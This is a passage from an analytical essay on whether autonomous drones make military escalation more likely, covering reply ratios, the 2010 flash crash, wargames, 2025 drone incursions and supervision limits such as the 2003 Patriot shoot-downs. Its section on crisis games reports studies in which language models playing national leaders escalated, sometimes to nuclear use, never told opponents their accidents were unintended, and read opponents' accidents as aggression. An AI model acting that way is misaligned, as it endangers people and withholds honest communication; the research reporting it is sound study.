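If a person takes half an hour and then approves every reply, the reply ratio is the same as with the software, and the same 32 strikes will occur, only later. The delay helps because it gives somebody time to intervene. In May 2025, six and a quarter hours passed between the first attempt to use the hotline between Indian and Pakistani generals and their agreement to stop. At 40 km and a ratio of 1.2, that would be enough time for 25 rounds of automatic replies, or about 570 strikes. If each round included a 30-minute decision, there would be time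 for eight rounds, or about 21 strikes.

An exchange of slow drones could escalate severely in an afternoon, faster than diplomacy usually works. But commanders would have time to notice and order their own launchers to stop, provided the launchers could still receive the order.

### Where seconds do matter

Interception leaves people the least time, but it adds nothing to the reply ratio because it does not strike the other side. However, Altmann and Sauer mention advanced systems that automatically target the source of incoming fire. They don't name any, and "target" might mean aiming without firing. A system that did fire would reply within seconds of detecting an attack, and if the enemy had the same equipment, each side's fire would trigger the other's.

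Seconds also matter at short range. A drone flying at 185 km/h covers 2 km in 39 seconds. Loitering munitions make such short flights more likely than other weapons do, because they can wait in the air close to their targets. If both sides kept these drones circling over the front, the flight times in the table would no longer apply. At 2 km, with 10 seconds for detection in each round, ten rounds would take about eight minutes. A person could still interrupt the exchange but would have little time to consider each reply.

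Flight time also no longer delays the reply if a side responds to a launch without waiting for the impact. During the Cold War, planners called this launching on warning. An army might adopt it because it expects the incoming drones to destroy its own drones on the ground. Each round then lasts only as long as it takes to detect a launch. At 2 minutes per round, the two sides would launch ten rounds of replies within 20 minutes, whatever the distance between them. If they were 400 km apart, all those drones would be in the air before the first one hit anything.

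Retaliating when a launch is reported, rather than after an impact, also makes false alarms more dangerous, because the only evidence is a sensor reading and there is no crater to inspect. Few armies could reliably detect a small drone taking off 400 km away.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article about AI and nuclear weapons, sets out both sides of the dispute over how likely governments are to accept such arrangements. One position is that leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war before they have time to think might launch on warning, or delegate in advance the authority to launch. The other is that leaders generally want to keep their freedom to choose, and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have good reasons not to automate the most important decisions. According to the article, there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question,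 because the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system gives some support to each position. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. The Soviet government therefore designed a largely automatic path to retaliation, apparently because it feared losing its leaders. But the system was designed to try headquarters first, and historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Governments might automate drones with small warheads more readily than nuclear weapons, since each mistake would do less damage.

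### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can control. In *Foreign Policy* in 2018, he compared it to a flash crash, in which financial market prices collapse within minutes. Regulators can take a share off the market if its price moves too quickly, he wrote, but battlefields have no such fail-safe. According to AI and Faith's review of his book *Army of None*, he chose the comparison because automated trading and autonomous weapons both involve fast, adversarial interactions in complex and uncontrolled surroundings.

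Competition gives each army a reason to delegate more to machines than it would like, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, as saying in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where things happen faster than human reaction time, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the country to reconsider. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, says that armed forces don't necessarily want to take people out of the loop, but they fear the speed of rivals that do.

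Altmann and Sauer imagine a political crisis in which two swarms of armed drones are close together. Each side's software monitors the other swarm for signs of an attack and must evade or counter-attack at once or risk losing its drones. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an abrupt manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the shooting. As with other encounters between opposing systems, neither side could test the interaction beforehand.

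The claim covers only conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons. This fits the reply ratio, since the product is zero if either side makes no automatic replies. That side's commanders may still order a reply themselves.

Cold War false alarms are the main historical evidence for the value of slow human decisions. Soviet and American warning systems reported attacks that were not happening, for reasons that included sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of an American attack and reported it as a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer argue that people had time to check such warnings because bombers and cruise missiles took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes.

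By that standard, many drone strikes would also leave enough time. A drone launched from 40 km away takes about as long to arrive as some of those ballistic missiles, and one launched from 400 km away takes hours. The flash-war argument claims both that strikes would trigger further strikes and that this would happen too fast for humans to control. The first claim is much easier to defend, because it requires only a product above 1. The second also requires short distances, launch on warning or weapons far faster than today's loitering munitions. Altmann and Sauer's scenario meets that condition because its two swarms are side by side.

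### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in about 36 minutes. The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), was written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. It traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth about $50,000.

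At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when anyone else, including other programs, traded more.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how they bought for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. The extra volume made the fund's program speed up. For the next minute and a half, the fast traders passed contracts back and forth because few other buyers were left.

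According to the official report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), investors who wanted to sell and not quickly buy back had sold more than 80,000 contracts net by 2:45, while those who wanted to buy and hold had bought only about 50,000. The fund's program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. The price had fallen by 5.1% in 13 minutes. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

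At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is meant to prevent cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. Each such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next, so stop orders closely resemble automatic replies. The exchange's computer halts trading if the cascade would carry the price outside a preset range, in this case six index points in either direction. During the halt, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but none are executed. An auction then sets a new starting price.

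During the five-second pause, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew, according to the official report. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause had therefore worked without switching off the program that started the trouble.

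The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is decent but limited. Slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) date the start of the rebound to the pause. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing orders, but it has an interest in saying so. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the safeguard had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news were moving the market. Nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the pause, and bargain hunters might have returned anyway.

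The pause also covered only one market, and individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some of those sales came from small investors' stop orders. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares.

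### How much the fast traders were to blame

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined every E-mini trade on 6 May, the day of the crash, and on the three days before, using confidential records that identified the accounts. It classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts active on 6 May as high-frequency traders. A 2014 revision concluded that these traders contributed to the crash by rushing to take the last contracts on offer at each price, which sped up the fall, but that they did not cause it.

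The later, peer-reviewed version by Kirilenko and colleagues emphasises instead that the relationship between the fast traders' holdings and price changes was statistically the same during the fall as on the previous three days. All the short-term traders together, fast and slow, never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

The crash came from a large sale, a thin market and programs that reacted to one another's trades, which is probably the most useful finding for anyone thinking about weapons. The fast traders' programs behaved as they usually did, and the fund's program followed its instruction to sell 9% of trading volume, so a test of any one of them alone might well have found nothing wrong.

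The order of events is well established, but how much of the fall to blame on the mutual fund is less certain. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants doubted the official explanation that the fund's sale was the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues mention an analysis by the data firm Nanex, which argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately. They also cite other researchers who found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. Their own study is not fully independent of the official report, because all four authors had worked for one of the regulators or under contract to it, and the report drew on their early results.

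### What a market has and a battlefield lacks

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law sees "striking parallels" between the crash and the risk from interacting military AI systems. The parallel is closest in how the trouble starts, since programs that work as intended can trigger one another. Their owners can't foresee this because they don't know the rules the other programs follow. The comparison is much weaker for how the trouble ends.

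All E-mini trading passes through one exchange, whose computer can stop everyone at once, but no common computer handles the strikes of two enemies. Altmann and Sauer's main reservation about the comparison is that no authority stands above states to enforce shared rules, and Scharre makes the same point about battlefields. An army that paused on its own could not be sure that its enemy would pause too.

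During the crash, anyone who believed the contracts had become too cheap could also profit by buying them, and those purchases pushed the price back up. Few people profit as directly from ending an exchange of strikes. A pause might give officials time to check a false alarm or telephone the enemy, but it would also give crews time to reload.

A government also cannot undo a strike. Markets recovered most of their losses, which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts at about $1 trillion, within half an hour. Exchanges can even cancel trades made at absurd prices, and CME Group asked for uniform standards for doing so. A government that learns its automatic counterstrike hit a barracks by mistake can only apologise and pay compensation.

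An exchange of drone strikes is easier to calm than a market crash in one respect, because it shrinks when a participant stops. A drone battery that stops firing removes a reply, whereas a nervous trader who stops trading removes a potential buyer and makes the crash worse. Software that shuts down whenever its confidence is low, which would be a hazard in a market, would therefore limit escalation in a war, although it might leave the battery's own troops exposed.

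A pause between two armies would also have to be much longer than the five-second pause in Chicago, which was enough because no trades were still on their way when the market reopened. Drones already in the air would keep flying during a pause unless they carried receivers for a recall order. From 40 km away, the last of them would land 13 minutes after launch, and from 400 km, more than two hours after. If the automatic replies resumed before they landed, those drones would start the exchange again.

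## Evidence on whether autonomy makes escalation more likely

In wars so far, people seem to have made the decisions to retaliate. Autonomous drones could still make escalation more likely by changing how readily leaders use force, how they interpret an enemy's mistake or how hard they hit back. Researchers have tested some of these effects in wargames and surveys, though mostly with remotely piloted aircraft. Incidents in 2025 in which drones strayed across borders provide rougher evidence.

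### Fewer lives at risk

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that going to war does less political damage to a government that can fight without losing soldiers. They expect less domestic opposition to wars against much weaker enemies, and more "low intensity" conflicts between equals, any of which could escalate. They think better software would make this worse because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers. They did not test these claims experimentally.

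Moral hazard occurs when people take more risks because they don't bear the consequences themselves. The Forge cites as an example a 2023 incident over the Black Sea, in which a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. The Russian commanders probably expected no severe American response because the drone had no crew. The missing crew may well have encouraged the provocation, but the United States did not retaliate with force, so the incident doesn't show that such provocations lead to escalation.

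In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, cites earlier research in which US presidents, security officials and the American public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. He accepts that drones make confrontations more frequent but disputes that they make each one more dangerous.

### Seven games about a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg argues that losing a machine makes leaders less angry than losing a crew, and gives them less reason to destroy whatever shot it down. No crew are captured or killed when a drone is lost, so a government can also more easily keep quiet about the loss.

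He tested this on 28 Americans with military experience, in seven teams of three to five. Each team played a US military planning cell during a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams heard that they had lost a Predator drone. The other three heard that they had lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people on board. The scenario was otherwise identical.

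None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force nearby. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. The drone teams still worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected.

The split is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven teams. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they had lost, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group only 1 time in 35.

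Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey. They chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so pilot deaths alone don't explain the difference.

Two real incidents follow the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Iran's destruction of an American drone in 2019 fits the pattern less well, because President Trump ordered a strike before cancelling it. He said afterwards that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

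Deaths don't always lead to strikes either. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

This evidence does not settle whether drones lead to more escalation overall, because that depends on how many confrontations occur as well as how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose crewed aircraft lead to 10 confrontations a year, each with a 10% chance of escalating, while drones lead to 30, each with a 4% chance. The expected number of escalations is then 1 a year with crewed aircraft and 1.2 with drones, even though each drone confrontation is less likely to escalate.

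In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues for both effects. In another wargame, he found that players may be more inclined to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. His experiments show the direction of each effect, but they don't give effect sizes that can be multiplied together.

### Losing a drone and being hit by one

In these games, the side that showed restraint had lost an unarmed drone. In an exchange of kamikaze drones, the attacker expects to lose its drone, and the side deciding whether to retaliate has usually been hit by one and may have lost soldiers. The drone's lack of a crew gives that side no reason to be lenient.

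Lin-Greenberg's result applies best when one country shoots down another's drone before it does any damage. Even then, the country that shot it down may retaliate. After destroying an Iranian drone in 2018, Israel bombed the airbase the drone had come from.

The games have other limits, several of which Lin-Greenberg acknowledges. The teams faced a script rather than an opponent, and all the players were American. Military planners may also weigh public opinion less than elected leaders do. He expects restraint to weaken if an enemy keeps shooting drones down, particularly for a country that has few. The drone in the games, a Predator, also had a remote pilot. Both sides might judge a drone differently if it had chosen its own target, and the games did not test that.

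A related argument is that drones give leaders an option short of open war. A leader who would otherwise choose between a speech and an air raid can send a drone instead. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", using the strategist Herman Kahn's metaphor for the steps between a disagreement and all-out war.

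Drones can also make escalation easier by giving states more intermediate steps. Jason Lyall has suggested that cheap drones help states reopen frozen conflicts, and Azerbaijan's 2020 offensive is an obvious candidate. In May 2025, India and Pakistan both had drones they could use as a step short of crewed air raids, but they still ended up firing missiles at each other's airbases. No one knows whether they would have done so sooner without the drones.

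### When a malfunction looks like an attack

When a drone hits a building, people on the ground cannot easily tell whether its owner intended the strike. The Forge argues that automation is therefore dangerous even if it reduces the number of errors, because a supervisor may not notice the remaining errors in time and the other side may mistake them for aggression.

The Forge's main historical example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The Forge says the ship's automated Aegis system mistook the airliner for a fighter. But the US Navy's inquiry found that the system had recorded the airliner's climb correctly and that the crew had misread it, so the case is a poor example of machine error.

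The United States called its 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 a mistake, but Iran's leaders refused to accept that it was an accident and denounced it as a massacre. Even so, Iran did not widen its war with Iraq, and about two weeks later it accepted a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire.

Survey experiments on how people judge autonomous weapons and their mistakes have mostly measured approval or blame. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with Americans, tested three possible reasons for opposing "killer robots": accidents, unclear responsibility and the indignity of being killed by a machine. It found that support depends on how prone to error people believe the weapons are.

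A newer cross-national experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), examines the risk of misidentifying targets and the type of adversary. According to the paper, earlier experiments used almost entirely American respondents and often specified terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval. Terrorist targets are also a poor stand-in for another state's army, which can strike back.

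In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham had 628 participants read short stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed an agent more for breaking a norm, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. In their third study, blaming one agent reduced the blame on the other. A government that could convince its enemy that software was at fault might therefore draw some anger away from its commanders. But an enemy would be hard to convince, and the participants, unlike a state that had been attacked, had lost nothing.

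None of these studies tests the decision that matters most for escalation, which is how a state responds when a foreign drone kills its soldiers. An experiment could tell officers that a foreign drone has killed soldiers at their base, and vary whether the drone had a pilot and whether its owner admits a malfunction. The officers would then choose a response, as in Lin-Greenberg's survey.

### Drones that strayed in 2025

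Several drones from the war in Ukraine ended up in countries not fighting in it. Their governments had to judge whether someone had sent the drones on purpose, often with little more than a radar track and some wreckage.

The largest incident took place in Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones crossed the border during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and allied jets shot down up to four of them. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, insisted it was not a mistake. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned any strikes on Polish targets, and Belarus said jamming had made drones lose their way. President Trump thought it could have been a mistake.

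The number of drones makes a simple navigation error less plausible, although jamming can mislead many drones at once. Many of the drones were apparently unarmed decoys, which fits either a probe of Polish defences or a diversion over Ukraine that went astray. Nobody died, and the worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki, seems to have come from a missile that a Polish jet fired at a drone.

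Poland concluded that the incursion was deliberate but did not strike back. It asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can request when it feels threatened, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern flank.

Other governments were also restrained, though they reached different conclusions about intent:

- **Romania.** On 13 September 2025, two Romanian F-16s followed a Russian drone that spent about 50 minutes in the country's airspace. The defence minister said that the pilots came close to shooting it down but held back because of the danger to people below. Romania summoned the Russian ambassador.
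- **Lithuania.** In July 2025, a drone carrying about 2 kg of explosives came in from Belarus and crashed at a military training ground. Lithuania asked NATO for more air defence.
- **Estonia.** In August 2025, a drone crashed in a field in the south-east. Estonian investigators thought it was probably Ukrainian, on its way to a target in Russia, and that Russian jamming had pushed it off course. Estonia blamed Russia rather than Ukraine.

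The Estonian case suggests that governments judge the intent behind a stray drone partly by what they already think of the country that owns it. They may see a hostile country's drone as a test when they would treat a friendly country's as an accident. This supports the fear that an enemy won't believe an honest explanation of an accident.

The next step in the argument, that a government will hit back if it suspects an attack, fits these cases badly. Poland had wreckage, a suspected culprit and powerful allies, but it did not strike back. It had suffered little harm, and attacking Russia could have started a war between nuclear powers. Governments without those reasons for caution might react differently, as might any government after a drone hit a crowded train.

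Finding those reasons also required people. Poland detected the drones and attributed them to Russia within hours, which covers the first of the three quantities in the reply ratio. A standing rule to fire back at the launch area would have turned the incursion into an exchange of strikes, whether or not Russia had intended it.

### The reward for striking first

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

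The strength of the temptation depends on how much the first shot is worth. Suppose a government thinks its enemy will attack with probability p. If it waits and the enemy attacks, it loses L₂. If it strikes first, there is certainly a war, but it loses only L₁. Counting peace as no loss, it does better on average by striking first if

p × L₂ > L₁, or p > L₁ / L₂.

If striking first reduces the loss only from 100 to 80, the government should wait unless it is more than 80% sure of an attack. If striking first reduces the loss to 30, it should strike when the probability of an attack is above 30%. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's temptation to strike first gives the other more reason to expect an attack. A false alarm that briefly raises the estimated probability to 40% would not justify a strike in the first case but could start a war in the second.

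The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied Schelling's idea to autonomous weapons in 2019, as Altmann and Sauer had in 2017. If these weapons act fast enough to decide a battle before the other side reacts, waiting becomes dangerous. An army might then attack early or give its own weapons more freedom to fire.

This argument applies less to today's loitering munitions than to missiles or fast swarms. A first strike is worthwhile if it destroys the weapons the enemy would have used in reply, but thousands of small drones in cellars and lorries are hard to find. An army that stores its drones this way has less reason to fear a surprise attack. Aircraft parked at a known airfield are a more attractive target for a first strike, because cheap drones can destroy machines that cost many millions.

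In *Swords and Shields*, Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, examines whether autonomy favours attackers or defenders. The answer affects the temptation to strike first, because a secure defender can wait. He notes that defenders can arrange the ground to confuse an attacker's software. Their weapons may also be cheaper, since they need less mobility and work in a place that their designers know. Autonomy could also help attackers, since swarms could overwhelm air defences, and a network of underwater sensors and drones might find the submarines that a country relies on for nuclear retaliation.

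He concludes that the overall effect is unclear, and it remains unclear after the wars since 2020. Ukraine's interceptor drones help the defender, but the Harpy is designed to destroy air defences.

The most direct test of whether machine speed causes escalation is a wargame reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying because a government that gives its weapons more autonomy as a warning also makes an accident more likely when tensions are already high.

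RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. They also found that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

RAND called the report exploratory. A game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but measuring the effect of speed would require comparing many games with and without fast autonomous systems. Lin-Greenberg made this kind of comparison on a small scale with his two aircraft.

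No government is known to have attacked early because it feared the other side's autonomous drones. Surprise helped both India's opening strikes in 2025 and Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, but both countries had taken their time and were not rushing to fire before the enemy's drones did.

### Attacks on warning radars and bombers

Cheap drones also let countries attack nuclear forces that they could not easily have attacked before. Damage to a missile-warning radar could make the country that owns it fear that a nuclear strike is coming, and would leave that country less able to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

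Ukraine attacked two such radar stations in May 2024. On 23 May its drones hit one at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite pictures showed damage. A few days later a drone targeted the other, near Orsk, more than 1,200 km from Ukrainian-held territory, but there was no clear sign of serious damage.

Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear policy had listed attacks on sites essential to its nuclear response among the conditions for possible nuclear use. American officials told the *Washington Post* that they were concerned. A Ukrainian official told the paper that the radars helped Russia monitor Ukraine's missiles and drones.

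Russia made no nuclear response to the radar strikes, and its government did not publicly identify any attack as its reply to them. It revised its nuclear policy that November, but did so amid a dispute over Ukraine's use of long-range Western missiles.

Operation Spiderweb went further in June 2025 by destroying aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around half of those were destroyed. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that the risk of escalation was going "way up". Russia replied with a conventional attack of a kind it had launched many times before.

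These events contradict the strongest version of the fear, that a drone attack on nuclear forces will quickly bring a nuclear reply. They are much weaker evidence about a conflict between two nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not mistake a damaged radar for the opening of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia also had other radars, and most of its nuclear weapons were on missiles and submarines that the drones did not hit. The bombers at the airfields had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an obvious non-nuclear reason to attack them.

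If American drones blinded a Chinese warning radar during a war over Taiwan, or Chinese drones blinded an American one, the radar's owner would have far more reason to expect a worse attack.

Autonomous target selection added little to the Ukrainian attacks, because people could choose the radar stations in advance and, by Ukraine's account, had also designated the targets of Operation Spiderweb. The new danger in these attacks comes from cheap drones that can get close to their targets, and it would remain even if a person approved every strike.

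### Crisis games about AI

Autonomy might also affect a crisis simply because one side believes the other has more of it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from early 2023 that varied how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its forces. The level of integration had no observable effect on the players' strategy. They generally tried to combine several instruments of power, including diplomacy and economic pressure.

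That counts against the idea that suspicion of a rival's AI is enough to make people reckless. But the games varied only what players believed about a rival, so they did not test the flash-war argument.

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. These experiments are relevant to software that advises commanders, but hardly at all to how drones find targets. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise a 2024 experiment in which all five models escalated at first and most showed rare outbreaks of violent or nuclear escalation. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis and reports that the two groups behaved differently. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), accidental escalation occurred in 18 of 21 simulated nuclear crises.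 No model told its opponent that an accident was unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so, and models took their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident than by AI decisions* objects that the simulated accidents could only make a crisis worse. This biases the outcomes, but it does not explain why the models never said their accidents were unintended. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reduced one small model's average escalation score by 48% by making its output less random, and by 57% by adding fewer than 50 words telling it to think about de-escalation. The results of such games therefore depend heavily on how the experimenters set them up.

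### How well the evidence supports each claim

Much of the remaining literature relies on scenarios. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* presents five in which autonomous weapons may change the course of a crisis between the United States and an adversary. CNAS (2024), the Washington institute where Scharre works, reviews risks that analysts have "posited" for the United States and China, such as brittle algorithms.

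Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that autonomous systems and shorter decision times could make it harder for great powers to restrain the smaller states they back. They say their probabilities express confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size. Analyses like this are a reasonable way to find dangers, but they don't establish how likely those dangers are.

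| Claim | Best evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew | Lin-Greenberg's seven games and survey of 158 officers, plus real incidents | Experimental support, from American military participants only |
| Leaders use force more readily when no crew is at risk | Research on willingness to deploy drones, and incidents such as the Black Sea collision | Some support, but the size of the effect is unknown |
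| Autonomous weapons escalate a conflict at machine speed | RAND's wargame and the comparison with financial markets | Possible, but mostly an analogy |
| The other side takes an accident for an attack | Iran Air 655 and the drones over Poland | Sometimes true, but retaliation did not follow in these cases |
| Fast weapons make striking first more attractive | Schelling's reasoning | Sound theory that fits today's slow drones poorly |
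| Autonomy helps defenders more than attackers | Kallenborn's arguments, and interceptors in Ukraine | Unsettled |
| A drone attack on nuclear forces brings a nuclear reply | Ukraine's strikes in 2024 and 2025 | The record contradicts it for Ukraine and Russia, but two nuclear powers have not tested it |

The best-supported claim in the table favours drones, but it depends on people deciding whether to retaliate. The teams in Lin-Greenberg's games held back because they discussed what a drone was worth and what Katunia might do next. Poland's government held back after weighing the damage to a house against the risk of war with Russia. An armed force that let software launch retaliatory strikes would lose that restraint unless someone had written it into the rules beforehand, including for accidents nobody had foreseen.

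## What human supervision requires and how well it works

The officers in Lin-Greenberg's wargames had 30 minutes to agree on a response, and Poland's government had hours. A soldier supervising armed drones may have only seconds to decide, with one screen and nobody to consult. The soldier can prevent a wrong strike, or an automatic reply to a false alarm, only by noticing the mistake and stopping the weapon in time.

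### What a supervisor needs

Suppose a drone's software has flagged a truck full of evacuees, and the drone will attack it in one minute unless the supervisor objects.

The operator has a minute to look at the picture, question it, check it and press a button. That may be enough for an operator who is already watching this drone, but not for one who first has to find the right window on the screen among a dozen.

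The supervisor also needs information from a source other than the software that made the mistake. A box on the screen labelled "military truck" only repeats the software's classification. Raw video is better, and a call from a unit that knows about the evacuation is better still. Before an automatic reply to a reported strike, the supervisor could look for a crater, check a second kind of sensor or telephone the other side. A display fed by the radar that raised the alarm would only repeat the alarm.

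An order to stop has to reach the drone, and jamming can prevent that. The supervisor also needs the authority to give the order. A corporal who needs the battalion's consent will run out of time, and one who has to explain every attack they cancel, but none that they let proceed, will probably cancel very few. A supervisor can also oversee only a limited number of weapons at once.

Supervision can fail if just one of these five conditions is missing. If each holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). When one is missing, whether attacks go ahead depends on the system's default. For example, if the operator falls asleep, no attacks go ahead in a system that requires a person to approve each one, but all of them do if a person can only veto attacks.

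### One operator and a growing number of drones

In this illustrative example, each drone flags an object every ten minutes on average, at random times, and attacks it 60 seconds later unless the operator objects. A proper check takes 30 seconds. An operator with N drones has an average of 600 / N seconds per decision.

| Drones per operator | Average seconds per decision | Share of time spent checking | Attacks that go ahead before the check is finished |
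|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 25% | 4% |
| 10 | 60 | 50% | 18% |
| 15 | 40 | 75% | 47% |
| 18 | 33 | 90% | 75% |

With 18 drones, the operator has an average of 33 seconds per decision, slightly more than a check takes. But the flags come in clumps, and a backlog from one clump makes the operator late for the next. A staffing plan based on averages would not account for these delays. With 20 drones, the backlog grows without limit, and with 100, the operator has only six seconds per decision.

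The table's figures are for an operator who checks every flag in turn. An operator who skipped flags that were already too late to check would do better, but would still miss many. The problem is worse when drones attack together, because if ten of them flag objects at the same moment, the operator can finish only two checks before the other eight attack.

If the rule is that a person must approve each attack, overloading the operator delays attacks rather than letting them go ahead unchecked. With 18 drones, a flagged target waits more than two minutes on average before the operator looks at it, and by then a truck may have gone. An army facing these delays can hire more operators, fly fewer drones or drop the rule.

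Experiments suggest a limit to how many weapons one person can supervise. In a 2007 study, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had naval personnel monitor and redirect simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance held up with 8 and 12 missiles per person but fell with 16. People had chosen those missiles' targets beforehand, so the limit may well be lower for drones that propose their own targets.

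### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects, and it can either recommend firing or fire by itself.

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when the computer of a Patriot air-defence battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't respond, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on the jet.

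Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their training had focused on recognising threats, with much less attention to false alarms. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet was about to change course.

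The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire and only one object to judge, but they lacked time and independent information. The deaths of the Tornado's crew are therefore hard to blame on the absence of a human decision-maker.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot's equipment warned of a threat, and he fired a missile that hit the radar. Nobody was hurt, but a machine's signal had started a small exchange between two units on the same side.

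On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had been tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. People were in command throughout, but by Scharre's account in *Army of None*, nobody decided to shoot. He writes that an officer gave an order to ready the launchers but no order to fire, and that the system, which was in automatic mode, fired as soon as they were ready.

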